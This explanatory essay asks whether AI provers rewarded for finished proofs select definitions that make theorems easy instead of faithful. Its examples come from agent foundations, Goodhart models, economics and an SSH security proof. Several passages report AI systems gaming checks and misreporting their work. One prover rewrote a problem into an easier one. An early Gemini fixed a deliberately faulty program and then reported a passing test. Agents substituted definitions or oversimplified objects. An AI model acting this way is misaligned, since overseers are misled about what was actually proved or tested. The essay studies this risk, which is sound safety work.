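# Do AI provers favour definitions that make theorems provable over definitions that are faithful?

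## What do proof assistants check, and what is a faithful definition?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics in a formal language exact enough for the program to check every step of a proof. The favourite among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft; the many others include Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar. Formal proofs took enormous human labour until AI began writing them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Using AI to turn ordinary mathematical text into formal code in this way is called autoformalization.

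A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what their names suggest. This is a small worry in most of mathematics, where the definitions are old and many people have worked with them. It is a bigger worry in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research in which people try to prove theorems about ideas such as agency and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) without an agreed definition of either. The risk is that AI systems rewarded for finished proofs will favour definitions that make the theorems easy to prove, even when those definitions miss the intended idea. Goodhart's law would predict this, since it holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people aim at it. The opposing hope is that if proofs take little effort, researchers will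 be able to write down many rival definitions of one idea and see which conclusions depend on the choice.

### Definition, statement and proof

Mathematics in Lean consists of definitions, formal statements and proofs. A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a natural number n is even if n = 2k for some natural number k. A formal statement is a claim written in Lean's language, such as the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof is the argument for that claim. In this case, if m = 2j and n = 2k, then m + n = 2(j + k), which is twice a natural number.

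Suppose someone typed 4 where the 2 should be in the file. "Even" would then mean "multiple of 4", which includes 0, 4, 8 and 12 but leaves out 2 and 6. The sum of two multiples of 4 is also a multiple of 4, so the same proof works with 4 in place of 2, and Lean accepts the theorem. Every step is valid, but "even" is the wrong name for these numbers, and Lean doesn't check whether a name fits its definition.

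Lean shows two blue ticks beside a finished theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, they mean that Lean could interpret the statement and that the kernel (the core program that checks proofs) accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A user can also print a list of the axioms the theorem depends on, which should contain at most three standard axioms. If "sorryAx" is on the list, this proof or one it relies on has a gap.

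There is a stricter procedure for code that may be deceptive, a category in which the Lean Language Reference includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it again, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file. This still assumes that Lean's logic is sound and that the checking programs do not all share a bug. Such assumptions can fail. In July 2026, the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) disclosed a kernel bug, fixed in the same release, through which a malicious program could get any theorem accepted, even a false one, with comparator running.

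Software engineers can keep looking for bugs of that kind, but they can't check the last assumption on the list this way, which is that the person who wrote the trusted file made no mistake in the statement. Comparator stops an AI system from swapping one statement for another. If the statement, or a definition it depends on, was wrong from the start, comparator will enforce the wrong one.

### A false Fermat

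How small such a mistake can be is clear from an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post defines a statement with the name FermatsLastTheorem, and the body of the definition is this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
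```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but it will never compile a proof of it. Lean strictly separates a claim from the claim together with its proof, whereas mathematicians loosely call both a "theorem".

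This mistake is fairly harmless because it made the claim false, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and eventually ask why. A mistake that makes the claim too weak is harder to notice. If the author had required a, b and c to be positive but restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat's short argument for n = 4 would be enough to prove it. The proof assistant would accept the proof of a theorem named FermatsLastTheorem, and only someone who read the statement could tell that most of the theorem was missing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) includes this kind of failure in its discussion of an imagined AI tool for proving inequalities, where the tool gives a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended.

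People who verify software know the problem well. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, from January 2026, says it is very common to accidentally mis-define a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial. Its example is a translation of Python programs into Lean. A proof that the translation preserves what the programs do is close to useless if it assumes that every program eventually stops. The post also warns that an AI system without an expert supervising it will drift towards the easiest route.

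A mathematician who knows Lean spots the false Fermat at a glance, but many statements are far longer than one line once their definitions are included. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has over 100,000 definitions and still lacks many that current research needs. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The definitions that matter for that proof take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

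Sometimes the gap is a difference between a paper and its accompanying code, not an error. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. Someone told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean had checked more than it had.

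### Two kinds of fidelity

The informal idea behind a formal definition is its target concept, and fidelity is how closely the definition matches that concept. A definition is faithful if the match is close enough. The word "faithful" covers two rather different situations.

In the first case, mathematicians already agree on a definition, and the formal version only has to match it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce formal proofs, warns that anyone can write a complicated-looking statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's versions of several famous statements, including Fermat's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, against the accepted mathematics. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm the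 match. This can be slow, as the sporadic groups show. But readers can compare the code with a written definition, and two competent readers who disagree can usually find out which of them is right.

The second situation has no such text. A researcher who formalizes "agent" may write exactly the definition she had in mind and still have a poor account of agents. Another researcher may think the account is poor but be unable to point to a line that is wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that finding fruitful definitions that capture what mathematicians have in mind is often the most important part of mathematics. They cite the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that the main difficulty in checking a proof is usually an inadequate definition. He also thought that mathematicians are more troubled by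 not knowing what an author means than by not seeing whether the author is right.

### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic treatment of the second situation, most fully in his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term explication for replacing a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. One first clarifies the vague concept informally, with examples of the intended use and of uses to exclude. Only then does one construct the new concept and use it in place of the old one.

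Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) quote and examine them in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap said that "considerable differences are permitted". Exactness requires precise rules of use, so that the concept fits into a system of other scientific concepts. A fruitful concept supports many universal statements, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. Simplicity matters least and mostly serves to break ties.

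Carnap's stock example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced this everyday concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, which he called Piscis. They deliberately gave up some similarity to the everyday concept because the narrower one allowed more general laws about the remaining animals.

On this view no explicatum is the correct one, and several can coexist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives the example of his work on how evidence confirms a hypothesis. Under one definition, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above a fixed threshold. Under another, E confirms H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without that evidence. If the threshold is 50%, evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 30% confirms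 it by the second definition but not by the first. Both are reasonable readings of the ordinary word "confirm", but mixing them can lead to absurd results. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation imply that every hypothesis confirms every other, and Carnap traced this result to assumptions that belonged to different definitions.

Fidelity roughly corresponds to similarity in Carnap's scheme. Provability, meaning whether the wanted theorem can be proved from a given definition with the available search effort, falls under fruitfulness, so it is a real merit. A definition of agency that led to no theorems would be of little use, and a researcher who replaced it with one that led to several would be doing what Carnap recommended.

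The two merits can conflict, however. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that they must, because an explicatum teaches something new only to the extent that it differs from the concept it replaces, so some mismatch is the aim of a fruitful explication. That may be too strong, since an exact definition can also bring out consequences of an idea that people had never worked out. But it is hard to deny that a definition can make more theorems provable by excluding cases, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the cases. The standard first-order axioms for whole-number arithmetic remain useful even though they also fit strange number systems that nobody had in mind. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that the whole method changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems were products of vague language. That is a fair answer if the original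 question was confused, but a poor one for somebody who needed to know about the cases that the new definition excludes.

Fruitfulness also can't be measured just by counting theorems. A vacuous definition, one that nothing satisfies, would score highest, because every general claim about the things it defines is trivially true. If nothing meets the definition of "agent", we can prove both that all agents are safe and that all agents are dangerous. Carnap, writing about Piscis, tied fruitfulness to connections with other concepts "on the basis of observed facts". Zoologists could find that a supposed law about Piscis was false of real animals, but a proof assistant has nothing comparable to test a theorem against.

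### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the search for mathematical definitions of, and theorems about, systems that pursue goals, with the aim of making advanced AI safe. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies a real phenomenon with almost entirely mathematical methods and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. His model is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had found a good definition of computing, they could prove a great deal about computers that nobody had yet built. One critic replied under the post that computation may be unusual in how neatly it can be formalized. The research group Dovetail, in *Pre-paradigmatic*, calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no generally accepted set of concepts, theories or methods. Much of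 the work is therefore finding definitions, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* defines success as finding ones that "become generally agreed to capture the relevant properties of AI systems". Researchers do not yet agree even on what an agent is. Levine sets out two rival accounts. An agent in the first, from economics, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. An agent in the second, from neuroscience, predicts what it will observe and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. Either account could be written in Lean without error, but a Lean expert would have no accepted text to compare the result with.

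## Why might rewarding proofs favour unfaithful definitions?

The argument that proof search will select unfaithful definitions is pieced together here from parts that different people have stated, often while writing about something else, such as verified software or the translation of textbooks into Lean. It starts, roughly, from the fact that software can reward a finished proof but can't reward a faithful definition in the same way. Some definitions make a theorem easier to prove than others do. AI systems now write many definitions themselves, and a system rewarded for finished proofs will tend to write definitions that help it finish them. If those definitions are generally less faithful, the reward favours unfaithful definitions.

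Most of the weight rests on that last "if", which is also the premise with the least support.

### The premises and who has stated them

Proofs are easy to reward. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about Lean's reliability, calls Lean very attractive for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) because it makes the writing of proofs fully verifiable. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) separates a "hard" quality of a formalization, whether the proof assistant accepts it, from "soft" ones that concern fidelity, such as whether the formal theorem keeps the logical content of the original and refers to the right mathematical objects. Software can check the hard quality by itself, but assessing the soft ones takes judgement from a person or another AI model.

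People who write formal proofs also know that the choice of definition affects how hard a proof is. The January 2026 post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* explains that they often choose definitions with the prover in mind. For example, a proof about lists may be easy if the definition works through the list from the front and hard if it starts from the back. Defining a sorting function from the front makes later proofs easier, and the definition is just as faithful because the function still sorts the same lists in the same way.

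AI systems now write definitions as well as proofs. In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) describe projects in which AI agents formalize a whole field, starting with its core definitions and building up to research-level results. They warn that a definition which is too narrow or subtly unfaithful can go unnoticed through several layers of such a project. Researchers in agent foundations may be more tempted to hand this work to AI, since they have no textbook to copy from. One commenter under *Why theorems*, a post defending the use of theorems in AI alignment, thought that formulating the right theorem was probably harder than proving it.

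*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a message to a system safety mailing list, is the source of the claim that AI systems drift towards easier problems. It describes a "particularly insidious" bug in which the model rewrites the original problem as something easier to prove without showing that the two are the same, and sometimes they are not. The January post has a small example from ordinary programming. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate fault. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass.

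However, the post's warning about the path of least resistance concerns only axioms. An AI system might use the axiom of choice because it makes a proof easier, and so spoil the proof for someone who wanted to extract a working algorithm from it. The post treats misdefined concepts as accidents, so applying the warning to definitions is part of the reconstruction. A reason to extend the warning is that a bad definition is harder to catch than an unwanted axiom, which Lean can list.

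Definitions that make theorems easier to prove may tend to be less faithful, because the awkward examples of a concept are often what makes a theorem about it hard, and a definition can leave them out. Nobody quoted so far makes this general claim. Jones says only that the rewritten problem sometimes differs from the original. A reasonable argument for the opposite view, close to what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, is that a definition that captures what matters in a concept should yield theorems more readily than one that doesn't.

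### Where selection can act

Rewarding accepted proofs during training can influence an AI system's choice of definitions only if the system gets to choose them, and many provers don't. *Sage* (2026) describes the "read-only contract" under which provers such as AlphaProof and Goedel-Prover work, searching for a proof without changing the theorem or any definition before it. This restriction can waste time. In an example from the January post, a user of the prover Aristotle had stated a theorem in a way that made it needlessly difficult, and the system spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof because it would not restate the theorem. But a researcher who cares about her definition would want a prover to leave it unchanged.

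Preventing the prover from changing a definition during proof search doesn't stop selection among definitions. Suppose one model writes 50 definitions of agency, and a prover that can't edit them tries to prove the same theorem from each. The definitions that end up with a proof will be ones that made the theorem provable, even if both systems are honest.

Selection is more direct when an agent may edit the whole file, because after a failed attempt it can change either the proof or the definition. The agent's instructions in *AIProver* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, forbid it to rename or substitute the definitions named in the informal theorem to get past a check. They also tell it to write the theorem early, with placeholders for any definitions it has not built yet. This is a sensible precaution against running out of time with nothing to show, but it means the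 agent fills in those definitions already knowing what it will have to prove from them.

In early experiments with Trellis, another such system, agents sometimes formalized something that did not match the intended theorem, according to *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026). Trellis now settles the statements and relevant definitions before proof work begins and offers them for human review. Any later change reopens the review.

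Revising a definition after a failure is often right. Pan and colleagues recommend it when later statements in a theory cannot use the definition as it stands. But revising only after failures creates a bias, because a finished proof gives people a reason to move on without rechecking the definition.

People also select definitions when they decide what to publish. A researcher who has tried 50 definitions and obtained 14 proofs will probably write about some of those 14. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth imagines a university department that maximizes its number of publications and floods journals with variations of the same paper. A field that measured progress by counting theorems could similarly produce many variations of the same definition, with very little effort once proofs are easy to get.

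### Four ways to buy a proof

Suppose a researcher wants to prove that operators can always shut down a corrigible system. She could prove it by choosing a definition that no system satisfies. For example, she could define a corrigible system as one that stops as soon as anyone presses its stop button and also finishes every task it starts. If someone can press the button in the middle of a task, no system can do both. The theorem is then trivially true, because there are no corrigible systems.

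A definition that nearly everything satisfies makes a different sort of claim easier to prove, such as "this training method produces corrigible systems". If "corrigible" means only that the system stops in at least one situation, then an AI system that resists shutdown until its power fails is corrigible, and the claim could be proved even for a training method that produces such systems.

Whether a narrow or a wide definition makes a theorem easier to prove depends on where the concept appears in the theorem. A narrow definition of "corrigible" helps to prove "every corrigible system can be shut down", because the proof has fewer systems to cover. A wide definition helps to prove "this method produces corrigible systems", because the systems it produces are more likely to qualify. If no system satisfied the definition, the first claim would be vacuously true and the second would be false.

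A definition can also contain the conclusion as an assumption. Here is a complete example in Lean:

```
inductive Button | pressed | unpressed
inductive Action | run | stop

structure CorrigibleSystem where
  act : Button → Action
  obeys : act Button.pressed = Action.stop

theorem can_shut_down (s : CorrigibleSystem) :
    s.act Button.pressed = Action.stop := s.obeys
```

The first two lines list the states of the button and the actions available to the system. The structure then defines a corrigible system as a rule, `act`, for responding to the button, together with a guarantee, `obeys`, that the response to a press is to stop. The theorem is that a corrigible system stops when someone presses the button, and its whole proof is `s.obeys`, which repeats the guarantee. Obeying the button may well belong in a definition of corrigibility, but then the theorem only restates part of the definition,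 and the interesting question is whether a capable system with goals of its own could meet it. This is easy to see in ten lines of code, but much less obvious when the guarantee is in an imported file.

The same code covers only an easy case. Its system encounters the button once, can't foresee a press and can't prevent one. People worry about corrigibility largely because a system that plans ahead might have a reason to keep its operators away from the button, and the system in this definition can't plan. AI agents have made similar simplifications in ordinary mathematics. Pan and colleagues cite a report by Rammal and colleagues that agents sometimes replaced a complex object, such as a manifold (a space that looks flat close up), with an oversimplified one. Easy cases are harder to object to than the other three, because researchers rightly start with them, but they do harm when a definition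 of the special case keeps the general name.

### What a proof does to the odds

How much should a proof change our confidence in a definition? Write F for "the definition is faithful", U for "the definition is unfaithful" and A for "the prover found a proof". Bayes' rule gives

P(F | A) = P(F) × P(A | F) / P(A)

P(U | A) = P(U) × P(A | U) / P(A)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(A) and leaves a rule for the odds:

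P(F | A) / P(U | A) = [P(F) / P(U)] × [P(A | F) / P(A | U)]

If faithful definitions get proofs less often than unfaithful ones, a proof is evidence that the definition is unfaithful. To update the odds that a definition is faithful after a proof, multiply the earlier odds by the rate at which faithful definitions get proofs, divided by the rate for unfaithful ones.

A prover needs two things to succeed: the theorem has to be true under the definition, and the prover has to find a proof. So each probability in the ratio splits in two:

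P(A | F) = P(theorem true | F) × P(proof found | theorem true, F)

and likewise for U. The split matters because better provers change only the part about finding proofs.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that 5 of 50 candidate definitions are faithful, and that the theorem is true under 30% of the faithful definitions and 60% of the unfaithful ones. Where the theorem is true, a weak prover proves it 5% of the time under a faithful definition and 50% of the time under an unfaithful one, because faithful definitions keep the awkward examples that a proof must handle. A perfect prover proves it every time. The counts below are averages over many repetitions.

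| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Proved by the weak prover | 0.075 | 13.5 | 0.6% |
| Proved by the perfect prover | 1.5 | 27 | 5.3% |

With the weak prover, 180 unfaithful definitions get a proof for every faithful one that does. The researcher would have to repeat the exercise about 13 times to expect one proof from a faithful definition. The perfect prover does nearly ten times better, but the share of faithful definitions among its successes is still only about half the share before any proofs were attempted.

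The weak prover's ratio is the product of two factors: how often the theorem is true (30% against 60%, or 0.5) and how often the prover finds the proof when it is (5% against 50%, or 0.1). A prover that found a proof of every true theorem would raise the second factor to 1 but leave the first at 0.5. Better provers can therefore remove the bias towards easy proofs, but not the bias towards definitions that make the wanted conclusion true.

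Whether the second bias exists depends on the theorem. The example assumes that the wanted conclusion is usually false under a faithful definition, as it might be if the researcher were too optimistic about shutting systems down. If the conclusion were true under 90% of faithful definitions, a perfect prover would raise the share of faithful definitions from 10% to 14%, and a proof would be evidence that the definition is faithful.

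The loss also depends on whether the failures are reported. On average, a perfect prover would disprove the theorem under 21.5 of the 50 definitions, and 3.5 of those (16%) would be faithful. Reporting all 50 results would avoid selection and let readers see that the conclusion depends heavily on the definition. The faithful share falls to 5.3% only if readers see just the successes.

### Does a wider search make it worse?

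Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and under the mildest of them, the winning definition does not get worse as an AI system tries more definitions.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, an intervention breaks that relationship, and in the adversarial form, other agents with different goals break it. An agent that rewrites a definition to get past a check may be an example of the adversarial form, but the regressional and extremal forms can arise without such behaviour, simply from picking the highest score.

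*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, so the team will do better than one chosen at random, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. A selector who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it by expecting less of the chosen candidate.

The same reasoning applies to definitions if we give each one two scores, one for fidelity and one for provability, which here means how little effort the proof takes. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

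fidelity = r × provability + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of provability. Choosing the most provable of n candidates does nothing to the noise on average. The winner's expected fidelity is therefore r times its expected provability, and the latter is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 10 this is 1.54, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For n = 1000 it is 3.24, by a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

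With a weak positive correlation of 0.25, the winner's expected fidelity is 0.38 standard deviations above average for 10 candidates and 0.81 for 1,000, so the wider search gives a more faithful definition on average. It probably does not give the most faithful one available. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the chance that the same candidate comes first on both scores at 18% for 10 candidates at this correlation, and the chance falls as the number of candidates grows. But ranking second or twentieth on fidelity is not a serious problem. If the correlation is −0.25 instead, the winner's expected fidelity is below average by the same amounts, and the wider search gives a less faithful definition on average. These correlations, like the earlier percentages, are illustrative.

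In this model, a wider search lowers expected fidelity only if r is negative. The equivalent assumption in the odds calculation was that unfaithful definitions have the better chance of a proof. Nobody has measured r for definitions of agency, and it could easily differ between sets of candidates. It might be positive among careful attempts by experts, because it is hard to prove anything from muddled definitions, but it is more likely to be negative among definitions that a system has revised until a proof went through.

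The other way a wider search can do harm is if the normal model fails among the very highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are, where the error is the difference between the measure and the goal. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are common enough, the correlation turns negative, and further selection is harmful. For errors of that kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more strictly than the top 14%, even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

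Their main results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the expected goal keeps rising under selection, a case they call benign. They also construct an example in which extreme errors are common and the largest errors occur with the lowest values of the goal. In that example, stronger selection on the measure moves the expected goal closer to its minimum.

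Definitions could plausibly behave like the second example. A definition that nothing satisfies scores highest on provability, and it is about as unfaithful as a definition can be. Suppose that one candidate in 200 is like this and always wins when present, while the other 199 follow the normal model with r = 0.25. A search over 10 candidates has a 5% chance of including at least one such definition, and a search over 1,000 has a chance of over 99%. If such a definition has a fidelity of −3, the winner's expected fidelity is 0.22 in the small search and about −3 in the large one. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because the large search almost always picks an unfaithful definition even though provability and fidelity are correlated for nearly all the candidates. Rejecting definitions with no examples would help, but a wide enough search might then find definitions whose only example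 is trivial.

The potential loss also depends on the starting point. Neth discusses a model, due to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an optimizer has limited resources and a measure that ignores some of what matters. In his example the true value is x + y, the measure is x alone, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Maximizing x pushes y down to zero and ends with a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the optimizer starts at x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, but a small gain if it starts at x = y = 2, where the true value is 4. If x stands for provability and y for the unmeasured aspects of fidelity, optimization can do more harm to an expert's careful definition than to a careless first draft.

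Researchers who compare definitions of agency have difficulty telling in advance how wide a search can be before it starts to do harm. They can count how many definitions they have tried and how many led to a proof, but they would need an independent way to judge fidelity to notice that it had begun to fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the corresponding point in advance for general-purpose AI systems either, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

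## Did researchers choose convenient definitions before AI?

The pressure to pick convenient definitions is older than AI provers, with well-documented examples in economics and cryptography. Critics accuse economic theorists of choosing assumptions to reach the conclusions they want. Economists usually talk about assumptions rather than definitions, but the difference is small. An economist can assume that banks never fail, or define a "bank" as a firm that never fails, and the same theorems follow. In cryptography, researchers proved versions of an internet protocol secure using a model that left out something attackers could exploit.

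### Cherry-picked assumptions in economics

Theoretical cherry picking means choosing assumptions because they lead to a wanted result. The term comes from *Chameleons* (2020), an essay by Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer that first circulated in 2014. Pfleiderer notes that a theoretical model only shows that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. A clever theorist can find assumptions that lead to almost any conclusion, so the existence of a model is hardly a reason to believe what it implies.

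One of his examples is the claim that banks should borrow nearly all the money they use. *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* summarizes the argument for it: people value bank debt because they can use it for payments at any time, so the more debt banks issue, the better. The paper objects that this conclusion depends on special and unrealistic assumptions.

A toy model shows how much freedom the theorist has. Let d be the share of a bank's funding that it borrows, between 0 and 1. Suppose that the debt brings society a benefit of bd, and that the expected cost of bank failures is cd². The net benefit is

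bd − cd²

If c = 0, the net benefit keeps rising with d, so the best share is 100%. If c is more than b/2, the best share is b/(2c), which is 50% when c = b and 10% when c = 5b. An economist who wanted to recommend a particular share could work backwards to the value of c that makes it optimal, and the proof would be valid. Algebra can't settle the disagreement, which is about c, the cost of bank failures.

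Pfleiderer doesn't mind people exploring strange assumptions. He calls the results "bookshelf models" and objects only when someone applies one to the world without checking whether it fits. He calls a model a "chameleon" when its supporters present it as a guide to policy but defend it as a theoretical exercise once somebody challenges its assumptions.

In a passage that appears in Foss's *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (2014), Pfleiderer describes how the assumptions get lost. An economist, Q, shows that X follows from certain assumptions. Other people shorten this to "Q shows that X", and some begin to treat X as plausible. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, they answer that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. The Japan Times' *Beware of economists who hide assumptions* (2014) compares this to the claim that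 jumping off a cliff is entirely safe, except for gravity. The same could happen to a theorem about corrigible systems if readers remembered that operators can always shut such systems down but forgot the theorem's definition of "corrigible".

### The filter and the defence of tractability

Pfleiderer's remedy is a "real world filter", which he describes in a passage quoted at length in himaginary's *カメレオン* (2014), a Japanese blog post. He says economists should ask, before applying a model, whether its assumptions agree with what they already know, whether it omits anything important, and whether the people in it do things that real people could not do. He accepts that this is partly a matter of judgement and that reasonable people will sometimes disagree. But he compares the filter to prior probabilities in Bayesian statistics, which researchers use all the time. Nobody needs to test the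 theory that the height of male actors determines the next year's inflation before giving it a very low probability. Without any filter, economists would have to start by treating that theory as just as likely as the theory that central banks affect inflation.

Economists often defend an unrealistic assumption on grounds of tractability, meaning that the model would be too hard to solve without it. This is very close to choosing a definition because it makes a theorem provable. The defence has some merit. As Pfleiderer (2014) grants, no model can include every market friction and incentive problem, and a simplified model can still help people understand the world. But tractability only explains why the author made the assumption, and gives readers no reason to believe the conclusion. In the toy model, setting c to zero makes the algebra easier, but it also produces the recommendation of 100%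 debt.

The economist Paul Krugman's response, which himaginary also quotes, was that the question to ask about an assumption is "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" Ignoring bank failures might be fine in a study of how people use deposits to pay for things, but not in a recommendation about how much banks should borrow. By the same standard, a definition under which agents can't plan ahead might be good enough for a theorem about thermostats but not for one about whether advanced AI would resist shutdown.

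Other critics of economic theory have proposed different remedies. McCloskey (2002), in *Samuelsonian Economics*, complained that theorists can wander forever "through the hyperspace of assumptions", showing that a group of unsocialized individuals forms a civil society under some assumptions but not others. She wanted economists to copy physicists, who calculate how large an effect is and then measure it. *Selection Bias in Economic Theory*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, argues that authors can search among possible assumptions for models that give the answers they, their funders and their referees expect. It proposes basing policy advice on a small range of standard models, mainly supply and demand with externalities and transaction costs. The author, an economic theorist, admits that this would lose a lot of further insight.

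Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply to Pfleiderer that economists should test suspicious models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them in advance. This would be the better policy if economists could reliably use data to tell good models from bad ones. They also have a point that a filter based on existing beliefs could screen out a surprising truth. But filtering models takes less work than testing every one that somebody can write down.

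In an interview published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, an economist defends modelling against McCloskey, saying that models keep arguments coherent and "lay bare the critical assumptions" behind a conclusion. A proof assistant exposes assumptions even more thoroughly, since a Lean file has to contain every assumption that a proof uses, but this helps only if someone reads the file.

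### A security proof that left something out

SSH, short for Secure Shell, is a protocol for logging in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. Cryptographers call such a protocol provably secure if they have proved that no attacker with specified powers can achieve specified goals, usually assuming that some underlying problem is hard. The theorem therefore needs a definition of security, which lists what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. If real attackers can do something that is not on the list, the theorem doesn't cover attacks that use that ability.

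In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) showed that SSH's encryption fell short of the usual theoretical standard. An attacker with enough control over the network could choose two messages and then tell which one SSH had encrypted. The researchers proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions met strong definitions of privacy and integrity. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) wrote that software with their recommended changes would "provably resist" several kinds of attack.

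Their model treated decryption as a single step that took a complete encrypted message and returned either the original message or one standard error signal. Real SSH software decrypts in stages because data arrives over the network in pieces. The receiver first decrypts a length field, which gives the size of the message and was missing from the model. It can check for tampering only after the rest of the message has arrived. The decrypted content therefore affects how long the receiver waits and what kind of error it reports, so an attacker who sends altered data and watches the reaction can learn something about the hidden text.

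Albrecht, Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009) used this behaviour to recover text from OpenSSH, the dominant SSH software. In the standard configuration, the attacks could recover 14 bits of text with probability 2⁻¹⁴ (1 in 16,384) and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸ (1 in 262,144).

The attack is more serious than those small chances suggest. A blind guess at 14 bits would be right just as often, but only the attack confirms when it has succeeded. For 32 bits, the attack is also about 16,000 times more likely to succeed than a guess. Each attempt broke the connection, so the attack mainly threatened data such as a password that a program sends again every time it reconnects.

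Albrecht and colleagues attacked the original version of SSH, which nobody had proved secure. Their analysis of the four modified versions that did have proofs undermined the theorem. One of the four would have been at least as vulnerable as the original if programmers had added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. Albrecht and colleagues also described how an attacker could tell two chosen messages apart with probability 1 in that version, which is the kind of attack the theorem was supposed to rule out. The other three versions resist the text-recovery attacks.

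Albrecht and colleagues traced the failure to differences between the model and real software, not to a mistake in the proof. If someone had written the theorem in Lean, Lean would have accepted it.

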